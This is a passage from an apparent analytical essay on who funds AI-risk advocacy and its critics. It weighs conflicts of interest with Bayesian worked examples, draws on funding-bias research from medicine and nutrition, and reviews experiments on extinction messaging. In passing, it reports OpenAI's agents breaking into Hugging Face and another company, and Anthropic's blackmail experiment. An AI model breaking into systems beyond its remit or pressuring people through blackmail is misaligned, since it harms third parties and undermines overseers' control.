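Bass makes a more specific accusation about METR, an organisation that tests AI models and that Amodei has proposed as an outside evaluator. He says METR is effectively on Anthropic's payroll because the funders it relies on depend on these shares. His post doesn't give an amount for any step in this funding chain. Testing the claim would require METR's income by donor, the share of those donors' money that comes from Anthropic stock, and any conditions on the grants. Even if the funding link is real, "payroll" is inaccurate because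 Anthropic doesn't pay this money and can't withdraw it.

Tallinn's position is easier to document. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on safety. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The article acknowledges that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so the ratings don't look uniformly favorable. It objects that a medical institute with such ties to a drug company would have to disclose them, while no regulator requires this in AI. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote a scholarly chapter on this area of philanthropy (Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*), so the academic literature comes partly from the same circle.

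Coefficient has since changed its practice. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that when Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will immediately give the shares to the malaria charity. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds, and the stated purpose is to keep its work on AI policy independent. This is a real and costly safeguard, since Manifund says Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. But it covers only shares Coefficient receives from now on, so the older Anthropic stake would need a separate announcement that first names the non-profit that owns it.

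A few funders avoid the problem. Astralis, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says no single donor dominates its budget.

### What the share listings could add

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Reuters reports in *Anthropic's public benefit fund* (2026) that the company had promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund a month earlier, amid a growing argument over how to distribute the wealth from AI. That stake is worth $75 billion at the listing price. Pollard adds that the seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, or $112 billion. The two pledges total $187 billion, about 65 times Weiss-Blatt's total. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charities in the world.

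Hardly any of this money has been granted yet. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe". Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety either, because charities for global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money. A critic who adds $187 billion to a total for "doomer" funding repeats the mistake of counting projections, on a far larger scale.

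Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it. But the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away are in OpenAI's closest rival, so the funding gives more reason to suspect Redwood of being too harsh on OpenAI than too lenient.

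At a public discussion in July, Berger responded to worries about Coefficient's dominance by saying he sees plenty of room for other funders. More funders would make recipients less dependent on any one, but that would help less if most of the new donors also got rich from AI.

People who give out this money also worry about how reliable it is. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, so their giving could shrink along with the companies. One colleague replied that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. Grantees also remember the collapse of FTX in 2022, after which some were asked to return their grants. Transformer's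 *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that recipients of Anthropic shares wouldn't face such demands, even in a crash, because the employees earned the shares legitimately.

The OpenAI Foundation may be the least transparent of the large new funders. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. In June 2026 the foundation said it was completing more than $130 million in grants under that programme. According to Manifund, it still hadn't published a list of them as of 1 November.

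### Two opposite charges about the same ties

Bass thinks the ties make advocates exaggerate. He argues that fear advertises Anthropic's models and helps bring about regulation that suits the company, and that the rising share price then funds more alarm. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint from within the risk side, arguing that effective altruism is too close to the AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to lead the resistance to the companies or the handover.

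What the donors fund is a partial test of both critics' claims. If Bass is right, they should favour rules that leave Anthropic's business intact or protect it from rivals. Williams's charge similarly implies that they will avoid funding anything that might stop the company. Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. A binding speed limit would cost Anthropic a great deal, and Tallinn too if he still holds his shares, so in his case the evidence is against both critics.

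Coefficient is harder to judge because a database entry that reads "general support" doesn't show which laws the recipient went on to support. One would have to list the policy groups it funds and look up each one's position on a pause, a ban on superintelligence, and the bills that Anthropic opposed or tried to soften. Either critic could do this without private documents, since the positions are mostly public.

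## Deciding how far a funding link should change your belief

Bass and Williams drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same funding ties, so tracing a payment doesn't settle how it affected anyone's judgement. A reader still has to decide how much less to believe the recipient, and for some claims the payment should make no difference.

### What a funder can and can't spoil

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, it is sound even if a cigarette company paid for it. Readers can add up the five parts of Weiss-Blatt's funding total without knowing who published her study of technopanics, and can check Jones's calculations without knowing who employs him.

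But readers can't check everything. They can't rerun Anthropic's blackmail experiment or see the experiments that a laboratory decided not to publish. They have to rely on someone else's account of what happened, selection of evidence and, often, judgement about what the evidence means, and money can affect all three.

Funding's effect on researchers' judgement is easy to miss. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compare the standards that Meta's researchers used for good and bad news about Facebook. Researchers often test a finding by its p-value, the chance of a result at least that large if there were no real effect. In a study of whether the platform improves well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p-values up to 0.1. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners estimated that leaving Facebook reduced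 votes for Trump by 2.6%. Correcting for the number of things they had tested raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. The corrected result would still have met the standard used in the well-being study. Both standards are defensible, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing the papers.

The philosopher Douglas Walton worked out when it is fair to bring up someone's interests in an argument. His *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law* (2007) lists six questions to ask about an expert's opinion: how credible the expert is, whether the subject is in their field, what exactly they said, whether they are trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the opinion. Bias comes under trustworthiness, and one sign of bias is that the expert stands to gain, financially or otherwise,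 if one side wins.

Anyone may ask most of these questions and expect an answer, but Walton thinks that someone who alleges bias has to produce some evidence. A grant record is evidence that an expert has an interest, but it doesn't show that the interest changed what the expert said. According to Scientific American's account of Walton's view, the criticism must also be relevant to the conclusion. For example, who paid for a survey is relevant to how far readers should trust its choice of questions, but Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which Weiss-Blatt brings up, is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous.

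Even when evidence of bias is relevant, its effect is limited. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Learning about the lamp removes your reason for thinking the object is red without giving you a reason to think it is another colour. Similarly, a reader who learns that someone was paid to give a warning should move back towards what they believed before hearing it, but shouldn't become more confident than they were then that the danger is imaginary.

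### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular danger from AI is real, and then an independent expert warns about it. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance the expert would give this warning if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the expert would warn in 80 of them. The expert would also warn in 180 of the other 900. The danger would be real in 80 of those 260 cases, so the warning should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 31%.

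The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the statement if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger isn't real, which here is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The rule is:

odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or 31%. The table applies the rule to other speakers, with invented probabilities:

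| Who says what | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert warns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Speaker paid to warn does so | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Speaker warns against their own interest | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 69% |
| Independent expert denies the danger | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Speaker paid to deny it does so | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 6.6% |
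| Speaker denies it against their own interest | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The paid warning is weak evidence because the speaker has a 0.6 probability of giving it even if nothing is wrong. If that probability were 0.3, the warning would raise belief to 26%, and if it were 0.9, belief would hardly move. The most useful thing to find out about a paid speaker is therefore how often they have looked at something and called it harmless.

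People who stand to lose by warning of a danger would usually stay silent even if it were real. A warning from them is still strong evidence, because they would almost never give one if the danger were not real.

A paid statement should still shift your belief slightly in the direction the payer wants. A paid warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there is no danger, which would be strange. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a claim is false because someone was paid to make it, whether the money comes from Moskovitz or from Andreessen.

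A paid speaker's silence can be stronger evidence than what they say. If the speaker who is paid to warn examines a system and doesn't warn, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.4, and belief falls from 10% to 1.4%. The independent expert's silence would lower it only to 2.7%. For this reason, a safety group that reports nothing alarming deserves attention, and so does an AI company that admits harm.

Accounting for funding doesn't determine how likely a reader should think a catastrophe is before hearing a warning. Two readers can agree completely about a paid speaker's motives and still disagree about the danger because they started from different estimates. After the same warning, a reader who began at 1% should be at 1.6%, and one who began at 50% should be at 61%.

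### Five groups with one donor

Now suppose five groups give the warning, all with money from one donor. A reader who treats the warnings as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 1.58 five times, or by about 10 in total, which raises their belief from 10% to 53%. That is correct only if, for someone who already knew whether the danger was real, learning what one group said wouldn't help predict what the others say.

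A shared donor makes that unlikely. If the donor chose all five groups because they were already worried, or would drop any group that stopped worrying, the groups will tend to warn together whether or not the danger is real. In the extreme case, the other four warnings add nothing to the first, and belief should stay at 15%. Most real cases are somewhere in between.

It helps to ask what evidence each group has added. Five reports that rely on the same experiment are close to one piece of evidence. Separate experiments can each count as evidence, even if one donor funded them all, provided that each group would have published the opposite result. The same test applies to people who call the danger a hoax.

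Repetition is powerful partly because people don't notice it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulated policy makers who could hear the same finding first from the scientist who made it and then from a propagandist, and who treated it as new both times. Without this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists. But the general pattern stayed the same, because the propagandist could still choose which findings to repeat.

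### Misleading people with true findings

The simulation imitates what the tobacco industry did after December 1953, when the heads of six companies agreed to use science to counter scientific findings. The simulated scientists know that one treatment works half the time and are testing another, which in fact works slightly more often. They report all their results honestly. The propagandist passes on to policy makers only the genuine results in which the better treatment did badly. Under many conditions, the scientists all concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was not.

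The strategy works because small studies often give the wrong result by chance. If the better treatment works 55% of the time, about a quarter of ten-patient trials will find that it works in fewer than half the patients, compared with fewer than one in a thousand trials of 1,000 patients. A propagandist can also pay for new research, split it into tiny studies and publish only the convenient ones. Someone who divides 1,000 patients into one-patient studies could publish about 450 real failures and none of the successes.

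In the simulation, policy makers were harder to fool when they consulted more scientists and when the studies were larger. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who had no stake in the answer but always reported one result from each side, and this also slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the truth. The simulations show that the strategy can work, while the evidence that the tobacco industry used it comes from historians.

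A collection of true stories about AI can mislead in the same way if readers don't know how many cases the compiler chose from. This applies both to lists of misbehaving agents and to lists of the failed forecasts that sceptics like to quote.

### Funders who pick people who already agree

Funders can select researchers as well as results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a class of heart drugs that doctors prescribed widely in the 1980s. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which come before most heart attacks, so they seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this theory, warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and the research team around him judged them by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Morganroth and Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead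 of years and cost far less.

Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and became influential, and even researchers without company money adopted his measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The drugs may have killed tens of thousands of people, or even hundreds of thousands.

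Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies paid him. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were dangerous. The companies biased the field without corrupting anyone, by giving more resources to researchers whose honest methods suited the companies' interests.

Holman and Bruner then simulated 20 researchers whose beliefs money can't affect. The researchers use different methods, some of which favor the worse of two treatments. A company funds the researchers who use those methods, so they run more experiments, influence their colleagues more, and train more of the newcomers, who copy their methods. This makes the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. If everyone starts with the same method, the company has nobody to select, so its money has no effect.

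Independent funding can make this problem worse. In the simulation, an independent funder who supported the most productive researchers gave more to those the company favoured, because the company's money had made them productive. Results improved when the independent funder ignored company-funded work when choosing whom to fund.

Either kind of funding could affect AI research in the same way. A donor who fears catastrophe will tend to fund researchers who look hard for dangerous behaviour, perhaps by trying hundreds of prompts on a model, and their students will learn to work like that. A company may prefer researchers who test models in ordinary use, where less goes wrong. Both methods are legitimate, and the researchers who use them may be entirely sincere. Holman and Bruner didn't study AI, so their work gives a reason to look for this effect but doesn't measure it. Still, critics who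 accuse individual advocates of lying for grants would often have a stronger case if they argued that funding can skew a field even when its researchers are sincere.

### Arguments that nobody is paid to look for

Several organisations pay people to think full-time about how AI could go wrong. Someone who finds Carlsmith's argument silly usually goes back to other work rather than spend five years refuting it. So a newcomer will find that advocates have an answer to every common objection, while most critics have never heard those answers. If ten people search for arguments on one side and one person searches on the other, readers will see far more arguments from the first side, even if equally good ones exist on both.

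But defenders of evolution have the same advantage over creationists, and they are right, so the imbalance doesn't count against the argument itself. It does make "nobody has refuted this" weaker evidence than it sounds when few people have tried. On regulation, the imbalance may favor the other side, since AI companies can afford to employ plenty of people to find faults in a bill.

Some people with objections may be afraid to publish them. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, wrote a paper criticising their field's methods. By Cremer's account, it went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and they both lost friends and collaborators over it. She wrote that some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders, and that these scholars said privately that criticising central figures could cost people money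 from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair but didn't want to be named.

This is one side's account of private conversations, and Cremer said she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified. She reported no threat from a funder. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, responded publicly that he was excited to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. But even a mistaken fear can keep people from publishing, and nobody can count the papers people decided not to write. The number of published criticisms from inside the field may therefore understate how many insiders have doubts.

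Company researchers can face a more direct risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, though Google described her departure as a resignation. They add that technology companies usually require their scientists to sign confidentiality agreements and get approval before publishing.

### How large the effect is

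The best evidence on the size of the funding effect comes from medicine, where most trials name their sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 in 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 in 100 company-funded ones would.

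Standard quality checks don't reveal the problem. Company-funded studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Some of the gap could exist because companies mostly test their most promising products, though the reviewers attribute it to bias.

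To apply the figure of 1.27 to the worked example, suppose half of all tested drugs work, and independent studies favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, or 50% overall. Company-funded studies would then favour 1.27 times as many, or 63.5%. If all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work, they would favour 47% of those drugs, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.7. If company-funded studies instead favoured 95% of the drugs that work, they would favour 32% of those that don't, and the ratio would be about 3. A favourable company-funded study would therefore count for substantially less, but it would still raise a belief of 10% to somewhere between 16% and 25%, compared with 31% for an independent study.

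Nutrition research has produced larger estimates from much less data. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. The people who classified the conclusions didn't know who had funded each article. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) gives the counts for the 35 studies that tested a drink's effects directly. None of the 16 funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable conclusion, while 7 of the other 19 did. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable conclusion over an unfavourable one were 7.61 times as high with industry funding, but the confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

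*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*, a later study of three nutrition journals, found that papers naming no funder reported statistically significant main results more often than industry-funded papers did. But a significant result isn't always the one a sponsor wants, and a paper that names no funder may still have had one.

Readers should also check whether a writer is quoting an odds ratio or a risk ratio, because the same difference looks larger as an odds ratio. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials favoured the company's product when only industry had paid, and 80% when others had paid too. That is an odds ratio of 2.9, but a risk ratio of only about 1.15. Lesser's 7.61 is an odds ratio and Cochrane's 1.27 is a risk ratio, so the two can't be compared directly.

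The available studies of AI research count conflicts of interest but don't measure their effect on results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that almost 28% had at least one author who worked for a company. In 2024, more than a third did. Bosten and Kleinberg count any such affiliation as a conflict of interest, even if the paper has nothing to do with safety or regulation. They propose adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form because the association that runs the field's main conferences didn't require authors to declare conflicts.

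Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that many researchers fail to disclose money from Meta. They found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's support, although the company's research blog lists more than a thousand people it has funded. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because some of those people may never have published anything the money paid for.

A 2024 article on AI policy involved clearer conflicts of interest. It argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed company ties. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted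 affiliations, but it still didn't specify which.

That was a serious failure of disclosure in an article meant to influence policy, and a reason to rely less on those authors' judgement. It doesn't show that they wrote what suited their companies, and the other twelve signed the same text. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. The resemblance proves little by itself, because people who honestly think the evidence is thin would also ask for more.

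### Whether philanthropists bias research as companies do

Lesser and colleagues argue that financial bias is worse than other kinds. One scientist may build a career on a theory and another on refuting it, so in a large field such biases tend to cancel out. But everyone a drinks company pays is likely to lean the same way. Lesser and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which authors' financial interests biased the conclusions but their other competing interests didn't.

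Philanthropists' convictions may distort research less than a company's profit motive does, but only when funders disagree enough for their biases to cancel out. A few like-minded donors supply much of the money for work on AI risk, so their convictions may bias it in one direction as steadily as a commercial interest would.

A philanthropist's incentives may still differ from a company's. A cigarette company loses money when the public learns that smoking kills, whereas a donor who fears AI wastes money if the danger is imaginary, and so has some reason to want the truth. Grant recipients may feel differently, because they could lose their jobs if the danger proved imaginary. Donors with a stake in Anthropic have a commercial interest in addition to their fear of AI.

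An AI company's interests are also harder to predict than a drug company's. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective. An AI company might gain from light rules, from rules that burden its rivals, or from a reputation for building frighteningly powerful models. So although the medical figures make some bias towards the funder likely on either side of the AI debate, we can only guess at its size.

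### Questions to ask about a speaker

The first check is whether the view came before the money, since the money can't have created a view that someone already held. Morganroth would pass this test, though, so passing it shows that a person didn't adopt the view for money but doesn't show that the field is unbiased.

A reader can also look for findings that the group's funder wouldn't have liked. A group that has published some is less likely to be one that would warn whatever the facts were, which lowers the 0.6 in the worked example. AI Impacts took money from Open Philanthropy and still reported that most of the researchers it asked blamed fears about AI largely on misunderstandings. Finally, a reader can ask whether the speaker would gain if people believed the claim and acted on it, which may differ from gaining attention.

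Amodei does fairly well on the first two questions. In 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. Anthropic has also published experiments in which its own models behaved badly, although a critic could call that advertising. It is less clear whether he would gain from being believed. A real slowdown would have cost Anthropic money when it was about to sell shares, but the impression that its models were terrifyingly powerful might have raised the share price. A reader who thinks the second effect was larger should treat his September essay like the paid warning in the table, while one who thinks he was asking for a real sacrifice should change their belief much more.

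The details of what Amodei supports would help decide between these readings. He gives up little by issuing a general warning, but he would give up a lot by backing a binding limit on Anthropic's own next model. The time limit on his warning about AI agents taking over the internet runs out in September 2027, and after that readers will need much less trust in him to judge it.

Andreessen's firm was already investing in AI when he wrote in 2023 that AI would save the world. His dislike of regulation may well be older than those investments, so money may not have changed his mind. But he plainly gains if lawmakers believe him. A reader would want an example of him or his firm supporting a rule that hurt companies it had invested in before giving his word much weight. Without one, his denial is like the paid denial in the table, which lowers a belief of 10% to 6.6%.

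Andreessen's partner Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. His agreement with Andreessen is weak evidence, since the two share a business. Andreessen also argues that AI isn't alive and therefore wants nothing. Readers can judge that argument without trusting him, but it offers little reassurance, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive.

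Swoboda and colleagues criticize popular arguments against existential risk, which suits the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works. Uuk's job could have affected which arguments they examined, how they worded them and what they assumed, including their demanding definition of superintelligence, so readers should be more cautious about those choices. It can't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which the numbered format lets readers check.

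They do grant the sceptics one promising checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. But the institute has campaigned for a pause, so this concession doesn't go against its interest. Finding that one of the later checkpoints would probably work would have gone against it. Readers who suspect that the selection was unfair can put an objection from outside the paper's scope, such as Thorstad's, into the same format and see whether it does better.

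## Finding out how audiences respond to warnings and to funding disclosures

Few people formally weigh the evidence when they see a headline about AI. Some critics fear that warnings of extinction make audiences forget the harm AI already does. Others expect audiences to stop listening once they learn who paid for the warnings. Both are claims about how people react, so experiments can test them.

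### The Distraction Argument

"Distraction Argument" is Swoboda and colleagues' name for the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that such talk has four particular effects, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts people from the harm AI does today.

| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reply of Swoboda and colleagues |
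|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | Executives had that power already, and in other industries they usually play risks down |
| AI companies steer discussion towards the future | There is little sign of it, and frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation |
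| Politicians legislate for future AI instead of today's | President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs |

They doubt the second premise too, because attention to one danger from AI can spread to others. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of a training dataset may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

People who make the argument don't all mean the same thing by it. Timnit Gebru distrusts people who used to promote AI and now call it a threat. The 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was shutting other people out of the discussion. Britain's House of Lords has been milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital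 Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, explains why concern about extinction might be incompatible with concern about present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations that might follow, no present harm can outweigh it. People who set priorities that way would have to neglect discrimination or surveillance whenever addressing them conflicted with reducing extinction risk. This is a fair objection to advocates who rely on that multiplication, but many don't. Jones's estimate of what it is worth paying to reduce the risk, for instance, counts only people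 alive now. AlgorithmWatch also has a stake in this debate, since it works on present harms and competes for the same attention.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on ordinary readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi showed people in the United States and Britain five news items on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in content.

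The 10,800 participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, 69 of them, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They also corrected for having run so many tests. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with no headlines:

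| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not the same measure | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not the same measure | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
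| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, corrected p-value 0.051 | +0.11, not significant |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three rows should show falls. Only one does, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, and it narrowly misses significance at the 0.05 level after correction. Study 3 was larger and found a small rise. Its p-value implies that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The difference may come from the design, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and each participant rated only one statement of each kind.

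People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming articles make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that attention to long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

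Reading five headlines once is very different from living through three years of coverage. Ratings are also a lenient test, because a person can give every danger a higher score, while the critics are worried about attention, which is limited. Asking people to divide $100 between causes would test the critics' claim more directly.

### Where institutions put their attention

Outside the laboratory, interest in present harms didn't collapse after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organisations in the field kept their funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current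 harms. The main exception was Britain's AI Safety Summit the same month, which concentrated on catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit will focus more on warming than on litter.

These trends don't show what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction, because interest in everything to do with AI was rising. Suppose spending on AI risks of all kinds goes from $20 million to $60 million, and the part spent on present harms goes from $10 million to $15 million. An advocate can say that money for present harms grew by half, and a critic can say that its share fell from a half to a quarter. Both would be right, but they would disagree about whether the extra money for other risks could ever have gone to present harms.

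The experiments and trends provide little evidence about who sets the agenda inside institutions, which is the part of the argument AlgorithmWatch presses hardest. Loi and colleagues give the example of Max Katz, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022 through a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this direct institutional influence. The example shows access, but evidence of distraction would have to include a hearing, a clause or staff time that present harms lost as a result. A senator's staff can prepare only so many hearings, so crowding out is much more plausible there than among survey respondents, but nobody has measured it.

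### Whether extinction is a persuasive message

Many people who fear extinction from AI have concluded that warning about it is a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want voters to demand regulation, tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

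Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

Making people choose between messages separates strong ones from weak ones better than asking for ratings does. But it shows only how strong each message is relative to the others, so a message that loses to one about children's safety can still persuade many people. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. One unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a badly worded line about extinction could have done the same to that theme's average. Choosing a message in a survey also doesn't show that a person would sign anything in support of it.

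Trippenbach and colleagues had already offered an explanation, which is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through all the famous open letters, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample, since a 1983 film about it, *The Day After*, affected both opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the film's viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities.

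In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's extinction warning on resigning from Anthropic reached a bigger audience than any before it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his resignation with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Several more senior people had already made the same argument.

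The main change was in the audience. Polls showed a majority turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about their electricity prices. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company in July, which made loss of control easier to picture. So the message test's results may have been accurate in 2025 but out of date a year later. The 100 million views may also have changed few minds, since people share posts they already agree with or want to mock.

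Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it and still more people hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

### Whether donors manufactured the concern

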